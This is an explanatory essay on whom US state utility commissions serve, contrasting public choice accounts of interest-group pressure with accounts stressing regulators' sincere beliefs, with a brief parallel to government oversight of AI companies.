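# Whom regulators serve: interest-group pressure and staff values in utility commissions and AI oversight

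## What a utility commission does and why its loyalty is disputed

In the United States, state utility commissions set the prices that private electricity, gas and water monopolies may charge. Depending on the state, the commission is called a public utility commission, public service commission or corporation commission. Politicians and scholars have argued since at least the 1930s over whom the commissioners serve. In the public choice account, officials pursue their own interests, so their decisions follow the wishes of the groups that can reward or punish them. In the public spirit account, many officials try to do what they think is right, so their decisions reflect the values of the commissioners and their staff.

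Utility monopolies came before the commissions that regulate them. A second set of wires or pipes down the same street would cost about as much as the first and add little for residents, so one network can serve a town more cheaply than two. Economists call this condition natural monopoly. The owner of the only network could charge more or less what it liked. *Electricity Regulation in the United States*, a handbook from RAP, a non-profit that advises regulators, traces price control to this unequal leverage between customer and supplier.

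Early reformers thought competition among utilities was impossible and saw two remedies, regulation and public operation. In 1907 the National Civic Federation, a reform group, concluded, "The question is whether it is better to regulate or to operate" (quoted in Beecher, *The Prudent Regulator*). Some towns chose to run their own utilities, and Jamison, in *Liberalization and Regulation*, counts more than 2,000 municipally owned electric utilities. Most of the country chose to regulate private monopolies. Ellis (2025), in *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital*, a paper for an advocacy group critical of utility profits, puts their share at about 70 per cent of electricity deliveries and 95 per cent of gas. In return for its monopoly over a territory, a company accepts a duty to serve everyone there and lets the state control its prices. Power stations have since been opened to competition,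 but Joskow and Schmalensee (2024) find that the natural monopoly argument still holds for the local distribution network.

### Who sits on a commission and who appears before it

Every state has a commission, as do the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, according to NARUC, the commissioners' national association. Most have three or five members, and a few have seven (Consumer Reports, 2026). The fifty state commissions had 196 posts in 2020, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Characterizing the Commissioners Now Serving*. Governors or legislatures choose the members in most states, and voters elect them in ten, according to *Voters in 9 states will pick the people overseeing their power bills* (Krawczyk, 2026). Terms last four to six years, and states stagger them so that the members don't all change at once.

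A utility commissioner's job resembles a judge's. Callers often ask why the commission does not fight harder for the consumer. NARUC's *Serving the Public Interest* explains that commissioners must balance the rights and needs of every party to a case. For the same reason, many states restrict private conversations between a commissioner and one of the parties about a pending case.

Commissioners rely on a career staff of lawyers, economists, accountants and engineers. Staff members often outlast the commissioners, who by Beecher's count had served 4.5 years on average as of February 2008. Some staff members advise the commissioners. Others testify before them as expert witnesses and make their own recommendations, and commissions usually keep these witnesses apart from the commissioners during a case. A few states, including Indiana and Vermont, put the witnesses in a separate agency. According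 to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Rate Case Issue Brief* (2018), the staff recommend what in their "professional judgment" serves the public interest, which is often less than the utility asked for. Whether staff members actually do this, and whose idea of the public interest they apply, is part of the dispute.

The utility appears with lawyers, accountants and hired experts. Large industrial customers and environmental groups also send lawyers. Many states pay for a consumer advocate, an office that argues for household customers.

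### A rate case from filing to order

A rate case is the formal proceeding in which the commission decides how much revenue a utility may collect and what prices it may charge. The utility usually starts the case, and S&P Global (2022) lists the common reasons as new investment, inflation, and changes in expenses or the cost of capital. The utility files a proposal with figures based on a "test year", a twelve-month period used to represent its normal costs.

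The commission then has its accountants review the company's expenses and investments and its economists work on how to divide the total among different kinds of customers. Staff and outside parties file testimony, the utility files a rebuttal, and witnesses face cross-examination. In Michigan an administrative law judge presides, and the Michigan Public Service Commission's *The Rate Case* compares the process to a courtroom trial. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission also holds public hearings, where any customer may comment, before the evidentiary hearings and legal briefs.

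Many cases end in a settlement between the parties. The commissioners still have to approve it, and under the rules of the Missouri Public Service Commission they must find it reasonable and in the public interest. A party that dislikes the final order can ask the commission to reconsider and then go to court. Many states limit how long a case can take. The limit is eight months in Florida, ten in Michigan and eleven in Missouri. In most cases the utility chooses when to file, so it can prepare for as long as it likes before that period begins.

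Most of the argument concerns one sum, the revenue requirement. Slightly simplified from NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, it is:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × invested capital)

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs, and the company earns no profit on them. Depreciation repays investors, year by year, for what they spent on plant. Invested capital, or the rate base, is the original cost of the plant in service minus the depreciation customers have already paid. The allowed rate of return covers interest on the company's debt and a profit for its shareholders. The company is not guaranteed this return, and it earns less if costs run over.

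Take an invented utility with 250,000 customers, all of them households with the same consumption. It has $1,000 million of invested capital, and each year it spends $200 million on operations, $40 million on depreciation and $30 million on taxes. The commission allows a return of 7 per cent:

$200m + $40m + $30m + (7% × $1,000m) = $340m

Each household pays $1,360 a year. If the commission allows 8 per cent instead, revenue rises by $10 million to $350 million, and each household pays $40 more a year, or $3.33 a month, which few people would notice on the bill.

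If half of the capital is debt at 5 per cent interest, lenders receive $25 million in either case, so the shareholders' part grows from $45 million to $55 million, a rise of more than a fifth (ignoring the extra income tax). Unsurprisingly, NARUC ranks the rate of return among the most controversial issues in a rate case.

The company and the households have the same $10 million at stake, but the company is much better placed to defend it. It could spend $1 million on financial experts and lawyers and, if it won, recover that money in about five weeks. A householder who hired one expert for one day would probably spend more than the $40 in dispute, and the other 249,999 households would share the benefit of any win without paying. The company therefore counts as an organised interest, a group with enough at stake per member to pay for lobbying, lawyers and campaigns, while the households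 by themselves do not. Public choice theory bases its predictions on that difference.

Customers also have conflicting interests. Once the commissioners have set the total that customers must pay, they divide it among households, shops and factories, so if one class pays less, the others pay more. The utility cares much more about the total than about how it is divided. A factory with a power bill of several million dollars has good reason to send a lawyer, who will argue partly against the utility and partly against the households.

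### Why the winner does not reveal the motive

Suppose the commission grants the 8 per cent. Did the commissioners give in to pressure or act on their own beliefs?

In a 1932 presidential campaign speech that Beecher quotes at length, Franklin Roosevelt charged that utility companies had in many cases determined who became a commissioner and had often influenced what commissioners did in office. This is now called capture, in which an industry turns its regulator away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Bribery is only the crudest way to do this. In a version of the theory that Beecher summarises but calls cynical and controversial, regulators come to identify over the years with the companies they oversee.

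Politicians also use "capture" more loosely. After Democrats won two seats on Georgia's commission in 2025, the Republican leader of the Alabama Senate said that "environmental extremists" had "captured" the commission, according to E&E News' *How Georgia supercharged sleepy utility board elections*. He was accusing campaigners, not the utility, so his charge falls outside the definition, though groups other than industry can also put pressure on a commission.

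Under the stricter definition of regulatory capture, a decision must depart from the public interest, and the industry's efforts must have caused the departure. A ruling in the utility's favor doesn't prove either condition, because an honest regulator must sometimes rule for the utility.

The reason is that a company cannot move its pipes and wires once it has installed them. A commission could then cut prices to little more than running costs, and the company would keep operating, since some revenue is better than none. Households would have cheap power for a few years, but investors who saw this happen would not pay for the next substation. Jamison explains the legal limits on price-setting in the United States as a check on this kind of opportunism by government. State law often reflects the same concern. The Kansas Corporation Commission's *How Rates Are Set*, for example, describes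 a duty to set just and reasonable rates while also ensuring "efficient and sufficient service". A commissioner who expects nothing from the utility, now or later, may therefore vote for 8 per cent because she believes the money for repairs would run out at 7 per cent. She may be wrong, but her vote would not be capture even if the error favoured the company.

Late in 2025 the Georgia commission approved a large programme of gas-fired power plants for Georgia Power, the state's main utility. The plants will raise bills, and the vote came just before two newly elected Democrats took their seats, as Krawczyk recounts. The commissioners may have been hurrying through a favour to the company while they had the votes, or they may have thought that Georgia needed the plants and feared that their successors would not approve them. The timing is consistent with either explanation.

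Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Average household electricity prices have risen nearly twice as fast as general inflation since the start of 2025, and Morningstar's *US Utilities* (2026), a note for investors, finds that regulators take more of the blame than utilities do. *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions* (Krugman, 2026) reports that outside groups spent millions of dollars on commission races in the November 2026 elections, and that Democrats won some of them in Republican states. Days later the president of the commissioners' association told her colleagues that customers and newly elected leaders were "questioning our foundational regulatory approaches" (Howland, 2026, *Inside the ‘pressure cooker’*). A commissioner who turns down an increase in such a year may sincerely think 7 per cent is enough, and she may also want to keep her job.

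The share of each request that a commission grants is also weak evidence of its loyalty. A utility that expects a cut can ask for 9 per cent to get 8, so a commission that trims every request may look tough while giving the company all it wanted.

### Some fifty bodies with the same job

Cases in which the pressure changes but the beliefs do not, or the reverse, could distinguish the two accounts. State commissions come closer to providing such cases than most agencies do. Some fifty bodies apply much the same formula to similar companies, but under different rules about who chooses the commissioners, how long they serve, where the staff sit and whether a publicly funded advocate represents households. The rules also change within a state. Tennessee replaced its elected commission with an appointed one in 1996, and in 2026 Alabama passed a law that adds four members chosen by the governor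 to its three-member commission.

The test has a weakness because states were not randomly assigned their rules. The ten states with elected commissioners are in the South, the Plains and the Mountain West, and Republicans held the majority on all ten commissions in May 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Nine states are holding public utility commission elections this year*. A simple comparison of elected and appointed commissions would therefore partly reflect other differences between states like Georgia and Nebraska and states like New York and California.

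People now ask the same question about the oversight of AI. Only a few companies train the most capable general-purpose models. Each could gain or lose a great deal from any rule, and their employees know far more about the systems than most of the officials who would check them. There are only a few years of decisions by which to judge the officials who oversee AI, compared with more than a century of decisions by utility commissioners.

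## The public choice account: regulation as an exchange with organised groups

The public choice account of regulation grew out of a 1962 study of electricity prices by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Claire Friedland. They found no evidence that state regulation had saved consumers money, and ProMarket (2022) traces Stigler's later theory to that result. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) explains why states might have commissions even if they did not make electricity cheaper. It argues that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

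### What an industry wants and how it pays

Stigler starts from the government's legal power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry can ask the government to use that power in four ways: to grant subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or promote complementary ones, and control prices. Airlines had collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies by 1968, whether or not they carried mail. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since 1938. Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread production.

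Powerful industries usually ask governments for favours other than cash. Stigler explains this with the quotas that limited oil imports when he was writing. The quotas cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he reckons the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But a cash subsidy attracts new firms, and the existing firms have to share it with them. A barrier to entry keeps its value because it keeps new firms out, so he expects every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry.

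A private utility's monopoly territory is such a barrier. Stigler also lists price control, though it is a favour only if the prices are high enough.

In Stigler's scheme a political party grants favours to an industry in exchange for "votes and resources", the two things a party needs. Resources include campaign contributions, jobs for party workers and the time a businessman spends heading a fund-raising committee. Some payments are harder to see. Stigler suspects that so many politicians are lawyers because every company needs legal work and can send it to a legislator's firm, whereas it would have to bribe a legislator who was a doctor.

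Even then the industry does not get everything it would like. Once politicians divide up a market, small firms get more than their share. By Stigler's figures, the oil quotas let the smallest refineries import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Regulation also brings hearings and delays that cost money, and it gives outsiders a say, so a railway cannot simply close a line that loses money.

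### Why a small group can beat a large one

Democracies often grant an industry favours that cost the public more than the industry gains. Stigler's explanation begins with how people vote. A traveller who prefers trains to planes can act on that preference every time she buys a ticket, but as a citizen she gets one vote every few years, for a candidate with positions on hundreds of questions. To use it well she would have to study oil quotas, farm subsidies and electricity prices, and she might save a few dollars on each. Most people sensibly don't bother, and politicians never find out about such weak preferences.

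Stigler argues that a legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries will find all ten working to elect "a more complaisant successor". The people who bear the costs of those favours can't protect him. No candidate can win on the combined support of everyone who opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies and unnecessary naval shipyards, because each of these policies has a few backers who care about it intensely and many opponents who only mildly dislike it.

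A small group can also share the cost of a campaign more easily. Each firm is tempted to let the others pay, as each household is in a rate case. Economists call this free riding, and it is easier to notice among three large firms than among ten thousand small ones. A monopoly utility doesn't have this problem because there are no other firms it could leave to pay.

The smallest group does not always win, because an industry may have too few votes or too little money to offer, or a well-organised opponent may stop it. Stigler expected a small trade that works for only a few employers to have trouble winning a licensing law, because the employers would fight it, while a large trade that serves the general public would meet no organised resistance. Utilities face both situations in a single rate case, because a factory can send its own lawyer to oppose them but households are unorganised.

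The regulator may also have far fewer resources than the industry it regulates. An essay in Chicago Booth Review compares the railways of 1890, which had 700,000 employees and $10 billion in capital, with the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated them. The commission had five members, a staff of 61 and a budget of $150,000.

Stigler tested his theory by comparing state limits on the size and weight of trucks, which by the early 1930s were taking business from the railways. States allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where farmers had more trucks, where the railways mostly carried freight over long distances (and so had less to fear from trucks), and where the roads were better. Together these factors account for half of the variation among the 48 states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana provide clearer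 evidence, because they let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railway.

Stigler's other test, on occupational licensing, gave his theory weaker support. Larger and more urban occupations tended to get licensing laws earlier, but more than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust".

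Economists had long criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways. Stigler thought this was about as sensible as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that preaching to the commissioners, or to the people who appoint them, would achieve nothing. Reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the railways. On the public spirit account, by contrast, it matters a great deal who the commissioners are and what they believe.

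### Posner's doubts

Three years later, Posner (1974) compared Stigler's theory with two older ones in *Theories of Economic Regulation*. According to the public interest theory, governments regulate to correct market failures. Posner, a law professor at Chicago, objected that much regulation covers trades such as trucking and taxis, where he saw little danger of monopoly. He added that nobody had explained how the public's wish for good policy becomes law. He found a modest version more plausible, in which honest agencies fail because legislatures give them impossible tasks. His clearest example was utility price regulation, because he doubted that commissions had the tools to find out what a company's service really costs.

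Posner criticised the political scientists' theory of capture, in which an industry gradually takes over an agency set up with good intentions. He asked why only the industry should be able to do this, and why an industry strong enough to capture the agency had not prevented its creation. The theory also did not fit the history of the railways, which had supported the 1887 law that created their regulator because they wanted to stop the price discrimination that was undermining their cartels. The same commission later supervised railways, truckers and barge lines, whose interests conflict, and the theory offered no way to predict which of them the commission would favour.

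Stigler's theory avoids these problems because, under it, any organised group can compete for the regulator's favour. The public choice account therefore covers more than capture, including cases where a commission gives in to large customers at the expense of the utility.

Posner preferred Stigler's theory but did not think anyone had shown it to be true. He called it "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it". For example, farmers are numerous and scattered, while a local power company is alone in its market, yet both are regulated. A supporter of the theory can explain the first case by the farmers' votes and the second by the company's unity, but could hardly have predicted both. Researchers had also picked industries that seemed at first glance to fit the theory, and had largely ignored the new laws on car safety, pollution and truth in lending, which no interest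 group had obviously pressed for. Posner knew of only three studies that tested Stigler's theory against looser ideas about interest groups, and only the one on trucks clearly supported it.

Posner was also troubled by studies finding that price control had little or no effect on utility prices. If groups buy regulation because it is worth something to them, it is unclear why anyone would buy a system that has no effect. One could answer that the commission is a "figleaf" that hides the industry's power from voters, but Posner pointed out that the theory as it stood gave no reason to expect agencies to deceive the public. He also found it hard to believe that a society aware of the problem could never build institutions to resist it, and he thought the United States had done so with its independent courts.

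### A regulator who divides the gains

In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, took up Posner's point that customers sometimes win. He reports that he and Stigler had concluded at the same time that a regulator will not serve only one interest, and he gives a mathematical reason.

In Peltzman's model, the regulator wants as much political support as possible. He writes support as a function M(p, π), where p is the price and π the company's profit. A higher price loses her support among customers, and a higher profit gains her support from the company. She should raise the price for as long as the gain exceeds the loss. At the best price, one more dollar of profit gains her as much support as a price cut that costs the company one dollar.

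The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Peltzman. Households buy 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs the company 20. Profit is then (p − 20)(100 − p). Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is (100 − p)² / 2. Because the company is better organised, the regulator counts each dollar of profit one and a half times:

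support = 1.5 × profit + consumer surplus

| Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (equal to cost) | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 40 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 60 (the monopoly price) | 1,600 | 800 | 3,200 |

To find the best price, set the change in support from a small price rise to zero:

1.5 × (120 − 2p) − (100 − p) = 0, so p = 40

A regulator who wants support will set the price below 60 even if she strongly favours the company. Profit is at its maximum at 60, so a small change in price hardly affects it. A cut from 60 to 59 costs the company 1 in profit and gives customers 40.5 in surplus. If she gave profit ten times the weight of customers' surplus, she would still set the price at about 57.9. Peltzman concludes that pure protection of producers makes sense only if customers offer no opposition to a slightly higher price. Even the best-organised company should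 therefore expect to earn less under a regulator than as an unregulated monopoly. The model predicts a compromise rather than total capture, with a price nearer the company's end of the range the better the company is organised.

If the cost of a unit rises from 20 to 30, the same calculation gives a price of 47.5. Customers pay 7.5 more per unit, which is less than the extra cost of 10 but more than the 5 by which an unregulated monopoly would raise its price (from 60 to 65). Profit falls from 1,200 to about 919, but it would have fallen to 600 if the regulator had held the price at 40. She spreads the loss over customers and the company because either would withdraw support if it had to bear all of it. When costs fall, she makes the company share the savings with customers. Peltzman therefore expects regulation to tend to favour producers in a depression and consumers in an expansion.

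A regulator can set lower prices for one class of customers than for another, and Peltzman shows that some customers may get a subsidised price even when the company wins overall. He also argues that when costs fall or demand grows, the regulator shares the gain between the company and its customers, so the most profitable utilities ought to have the lowest prices. He therefore does not accept high profits as a sign of capture.

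The illustration simplifies Peltzman's model by fixing the weight on profit at 1.5. In his model, each additional dollar given to the same group brings in less support than the last. The illustration also does not specify the source of the weight. A commissioner would order a price of 40 whether she gives profit this weight because she fears the company's campaign against her or because, like the one who votes for 8 per cent, she believes the company needs the money for repairs.

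### How pressure could reach a commissioner

In Stigler's account, industries make the exchange with politicians, and most utility commissioners are only indirectly involved. A company can influence commissioners in several ways, and researchers need different evidence to test for each.

Campaign money can go directly to commissioners in the ten states that elect them. In the other states, it can influence commissioners only through the governor or legislators who choose them. Peltzman assumes that this indirect influence is possible, because voters judge politicians partly by how their appointees perform, but the pressure may weaken at the extra step. If campaign money is the main channel of influence, one would expect elected and appointed commissioners to respond to it differently.

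The prospect of a future job can influence both appointed and elected officials. Movement between an agency and the firms it oversees is usually called the revolving door, and Peltzman mentions employing former regulators as one way for a group to reward them. Posner observes that time at an agency often raises what an employee can earn afterwards, which may make up for lower public pay. He argues that many staff work hard to demonstrate their ability, which a lawyer can do by beating the company in a hearing, so he does not conclude that they go easy on their future employers. A commissioner's later move to a utility is therefore weak evidence of a bargain unless her decisions also changed.

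The company also supplies most of the facts in a rate case, and it can afford better experts than its opponents. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, suggest that in the early years of state regulation both the commissions and the opposing interest groups may have been "outgunned". This is information capture, the influence a group gains because the regulator depends on it for facts or cannot keep up with its submissions. It can sway even a commissioner who wants only to do right. The company's money then decides the case, as the public choice account predicts, even though the commissioner has acted on her beliefs, as the public spirit account predicts. Evidence that well-funded parties win more often therefore does not show that commissioners are self-interested.

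Threats are the hardest channel to observe, because a commissioner who gives way at once leaves no contribution or job offer for anyone to find. Stigler's ten industries need not finance a rival candidate if the legislator believes that they would. Posner describes a "coercive" kind of politics in which groups win favourable laws by threatening violence, disorder, work stoppages or mere grumbling. He supposes that large numbers of people help make such threats credible, so threats may work better for angry customers than for a utility.

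### Why did states create commissions?

City governments regulated electric companies before states did. To run wires along the streets, a company needed a franchise, which was a fixed-term contract with the city. Then alternating current made it practical to send power over longer distances, and companies expanded beyond city limits. Lyon and Wilson calculate that by 1917 about three plants of efficient size could supply an average state. Massachusetts began state regulation in 1887, New York followed in 1905, and 29 states regulated electric companies by 1915.

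Stigler and Friedland (1962) used this uneven spread to compare electricity prices in states with and without commissions, drawing on census reports about power stations. About a third of states still had no commission in the early 1920s, according to an edited version of a paper by Peltzman in Chicago Booth Review (1993). Stigler and Friedland used regression, a statistical method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Peltzman (1976) reports that they estimated no effect on prices in 1912 and a reduction of about 10 per cent in 1937.

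The result that started the theory has not held up well. Lyon and Wilson report that Friedland later found the study had understated the effect of regulation on prices by an order of magnitude, although the corrected estimate was still only marginally significant. The essay in Chicago Booth Review puts the implied price reduction at about a quarter. A regulator that cut prices that much would be a poor example of industry control, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter.

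Jarrell (1978) raised a different objection. Cities in the states without commissions still regulated the companies through franchises, so Stigler and Friedland had compared state regulation with city regulation. In *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry*, Jarrell examined which states switched to state regulation first. The early states had competitive power markets and low prices, whereas legislators who wanted to protect customers from monopoly would be expected to act first where prices were highest. According to the paper's abstract, prices and profits began to rise after state regulation was introduced. Lyon and Wilson describe the same finding as prices that fell more slowly than in other states. Either way, customers in the early states did worse by comparison, and Jarrell concluded that the commissions had served the companies.

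But customers might also have had to pay more to get new power stations built. Because a company cannot move its plant, a city or a state commission could take some of its quasi-rents, which are the plant's earnings beyond the amount needed to keep it running. Lyon and Wilson cite stories of cities that threatened to let in a competitor unless the company paid a bribe. Many states also let cities set new rates on their own when a franchise ran out. If state commissions protected these earnings better than cities did, companies could have been more willing to build, even though customers paid higher prices.

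Neufeld (2008) tested this explanation with hazard analysis, which estimates how likely a state without a commission was to create one in each period, given its circumstances. States with more generating capacity per head, and therefore more investment at risk, created commissions earlier. Knittel (2006) used a similar method and found that states with low prices, capacity shortages or few homes with electricity also acted earlier, which suggests that they hoped for more investment. Neufeld thought state regulation removed a source of corruption and left people better off overall, while Jarrell thought companies gained at customers' expense.

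Giberson, in *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, likes Neufeld's argument but finds a gap in it. Even if companies needed protection from city officials, the argument doesn't explain why the state also had to protect them from competitors, when it could have defended several rival companies against the cities. Giberson also asks what stopped a state from seizing the same earnings itself. The gap matters because Stigler would expect an industry to ask for a monopoly.

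Lyon and Wilson saw that prices could not show which explanation was right, because prices should rise under both. Investment, however, should differ. A company that has captured its regulator charges more, sells less and needs fewer power stations, while a company that feels safe from seizure builds more of them.

They assembled census figures for each state at five-year intervals from 1902 to 1937 and measured how fast private companies added generating capacity. They counted a state as regulated starting three years after it passed its law. They also adjusted for the growth of cities and manufacturing, how heavily companies used their existing plant, and how much plant a state already had per city resident. The last adjustment matters because, on Neufeld's evidence, well-equipped states adopted regulation early, and they would have built more slowly anyway.

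In Lyon and Wilson's simplest comparison, the effect of regulation was too small to distinguish from zero. When they also allowed for lasting differences between states, they found that regulation reduced five-year growth by 46 percentage points, against an average of about 120 per cent in states without it. That estimate is significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. They found stronger evidence that regulation slowed investment most in states whose cities were growing fastest. From this pattern they calculated that an average regulated state would have had 75 per cent more private capacity in 1937 if it had never adopted state regulation. The figure is 195 per cent for California and 2 per cent for New Hampshire.

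Lyon and Wilson's test of the two explanations is the most direct, and its result favours Jarrell, but it is not decisive. States chose when to regulate, and adjusting for existing plant cannot fully remove the effect of that choice. Companies may also have needed less capacity once they could serve several cities from one large plant. Lyon and Wilson found that output also grew more slowly, which counts against the idea that companies had merely stopped building unneeded plants, but they concede that this finding is somewhat at odds with earlier work by Hausman and Neufeld. All of these researchers relied on the same series of census reports, so an error in those reports could affect every study.

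Neufeld's findings and those of Lyon and Wilson could both be right, because they answer different questions. Lyon and Wilson reconcile them by suggesting that states may have created commissions in the hope of attracting investment and then been disappointed. Jarrell suggested in later work that utilities had used their influence to inflate the value of their plant in the accounts. If so, companies could have appeared to be investing when their investment was slowing.

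The census reports contain only state totals, with no information about what commissioners received, feared or believed. The slow investment that Lyon and Wilson found could have resulted from commissioners who owed their seats to the utilities, or from honest commissioners who trusted the companies' figures. The legislators' motives are also unclear. States adopted commissions at the height of the Progressive Era, when reformers campaigned against corruption and corporate power, and between 1907 and 1913 many states also began to regulate insurance and securities. Lyon and Wilson accept that Progressive politics "surely played an important role". A legislator could have voted for a commission because he believed in clean government, while the local utility lobbied for the same bill to escape its competitors.

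## The public spirit account: regulators who act on their beliefs

James Buchanan won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics for his work on public choice. In 1987 Steven Kelman, a professor of public policy at Harvard, criticised public choice in an essay, "Public Choice and Public Spirit", and a book, *Making Public Policy*. He argued that many voters, politicians and officials try to achieve what they think is good policy, and that ideas often defeat organised interests. In a review of the book, also titled *Making public policy*, Ornstein complained that public choice had enjoyed a "largely uncritical cachet" since Buchanan's prize. He found Kelman's critique "basically on point", but a little too harsh on the subtler scholars.

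### Kelman on motives and norms

In the essay Kelman cited surveys in which people's opinions about public policy had little to do with their own stake in it. He also pointed to the health, safety and environmental laws of the 1960s and 1970s, which benefited the public and imposed costs on well-organised industries. Posner had already listed such laws as a problem for Stigler's theory. They show that industry can lose, but they leave legislators' motives unclear. A legislator might have voted for them because she cared about clean air or because she thought her voters did.

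Kelman later observed officials directly as head of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which oversees federal purchasing, from 1993 to 1997. His Nextgov column *Public good not always second to politics* (1999) recalls internal meetings with plenty of political strategising but also a lot of discussion of what would serve the public. The tone was "more like a seminar than a Mafia meeting". He was describing his own colleagues, and officials may want to look principled to one another as well as to voters. Still, if they talked about the public good only to win public approval, one would expect them to drop the subject in private.

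Kelman also warned that public choice theory could do harm even if it was wrong. Officials are more likely to put the public first if they believe that others do and that colleagues would think less of them for not doing so. A scholar who tells them that everyone in government is self-interested weakens those beliefs, and the claim may become true because people believed it.

Studies of economics students offer some evidence for this. Frank, Gilovich and Regan, in *Does studying economics inhibit cooperation*, cite a 1981 study by Marwell and Ames, who found that first-year graduate students in economics were much more likely than others to free-ride. Selfish people may be more likely to choose economics, so Frank and his colleagues add what they call preliminary evidence that exposure to the self-interest model itself encourages selfish behaviour. *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling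 Prophecy, and Economics* disputes the claim that economic theory has made managers and employees more selfish, and argues that there are limits to how far a false theory can make itself true. Students are also a poor guide to commissioners, who have had decades of other influences. Lawyers, at least, have had frequent exposure to the theory. Ginsburg (2002), in *Ways of Criticizing Public Choice*, counted 1,194 citations of Stigler and 979 of Buchanan in a legal database in August 2001.

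A 1994 essay in The American Prospect makes a related complaint, that public choice theorists slide from explaining what motivates officials to judging what should motivate them. It criticizes an article that proposed allowing members of Congress some wasteful local spending in the hope that they would then cut the deficit. Six months after the article came out, Congress agreed to reduce the deficit by $496 billion over five years.

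### Three industries that lost their protection

Stigler had cited airlines as an industry that regulation protected, but seven years after he wrote, Congress began to remove that protection. In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk examined how reformers won in airlines, trucking and telecommunications. In all three, regulators had kept out competitors, and the companies that benefited were organised and fought back. Most of the large airlines opposed reform at first, as did the trucking companies and the Teamsters union, which represented many of their drivers. AT&T, which then ran most of the telephone system, spent years trying to keep rivals out. Many of the gains from reform would go to travellers and telephone customers, who were as scattered as the households in a rate case.

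Derthick and Quirk gave much of the credit to ideas. Economists had agreed for years that these controls raised prices. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were a good example, because they escaped federal control and charged much less than other airlines for flights of similar length. Politicians of both parties took up the argument, some to help consumers and others to reduce the role of government.

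The agencies began deregulating before Congress acted. Alfred Kahn, an economist who had chaired New York's utility commission, took over the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977 and let airlines cut fares and enter new routes. The Interstate Commerce Commission relaxed its trucking rules, and the Federal Communications Commission, pushed by the courts, let competitors into AT&T's markets. Congress passed laws deregulating airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the end of 1984.

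An official who helps to abolish his own agency is hard to explain if officials want power and bigger budgets. Stigler's theory can explain abolition more easily, because an industry can lose political support. Peltzman later argued that regulation had let airlines' costs rise until the airlines had little profit left to protect. His argument explains trucking less well, because trucking companies were still paying large sums for operating licences in the 1970s.

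Derthick and Quirk chose industries in which reform succeeded, so their cases cannot show how often ideas beat organised interests. The airline case also cannot show that Kahn's beliefs were decisive. President Carter appointed him knowing what he believed, so the Board may have changed its policy because the president wanted it to.

### Where staff values come from

If regulators act on their beliefs, it matters who applies for the job. *Bureaucracy and Development*, a review article, recounts the sociologist Max Weber's view that officials worked out of duty, or "fealty to the purpose of the office", in exchange for security of tenure. An economist who joins a utility commission for less than a utility would pay her may share that sense of duty, or she may expect the experience to help her career later.

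Pay also gives officials little reason to work hard once hired. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), a draft by the economist Canice Prendergast, cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson's remark that the surprising thing is "that bureaucrats work at all". Wilson credited a sense of mission, which lets managers do without some of the usual rewards. The draft also cites Brehm and Gates, who concluded in 1997 that "the bureaucrat's own preferences have the greatest effect on behavior". Utility commission staff often outlast the commissioners, so older employees can pass a mission on to new ones through several changes of leadership.

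Professional training shapes those preferences before staff join the agency. An engineer may see a spare transformer as a sensible precaution and an economist may see it as an unnecessary cost, although neither has anything to gain from the decision.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), Wilson sorted agency employees by where they sought rewards. Careerists expect to stay, so they want the agency to survive and avoid scandal. Politicians hope for an elected or higher appointed office and try to please the people who could help them get it. Professionals want the respect of other lawyers, economists or engineers, and they follow the standards of their profession. In the same book, Robert Katzmann described how these differences divided the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. Its lawyers preferred cases they could take to trial soon, while its economists preferred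 larger cases that promised more for consumers.

None of Wilson's types is selfless. The lawyer who wants a trial may be following her profession's idea of good work, but may also be thinking of her next salary, as Posner suggested. Her behaviour supports the public spirit account only if she would do the same when no future employer cared about the result. To test this, a researcher would have to check whether her decisions changed when the industry began or stopped hiring people like her.

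### Sincere staff can be wrong

Some of Kelman's evidence of sincerity comes from the East German secret police. In his column, he describes reading secret memos they sent to the Communist leadership in 1988. He says the memos were full of imperialist plots and misled workers, which would have astonished a reader expecting cunning plans to keep the people down. The men who wrote them apparently believed what the party newspaper said, but their sincerity did not help the people they were watching.

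In *Why Do Government Officials Believe in the Goodness of Bad Policy?*, Klein asks a similar question about policies that most economists reject, such as rent control and farm subsidies. The people behind these policies seem "sincere, even decent" when one meets them, although critics blame greed or capture.

William Niskanen, an economist known for arguing that bureaucrats seek the largest possible budgets, offered one explanation in 1971, which Munger (2011) quotes at length in *Self-Interest and Public Interest*. Niskanen argued that no official can find out everything the public wants or order other agencies to provide it, so even a selfless one settles for a narrower goal, becomes an expert in it, and comes to identify it with the public interest. An engineer who has spent twenty years preventing blackouts may sincerely want a commission to put reliability first, though some households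 would accept an occasional blackout for lower bills.

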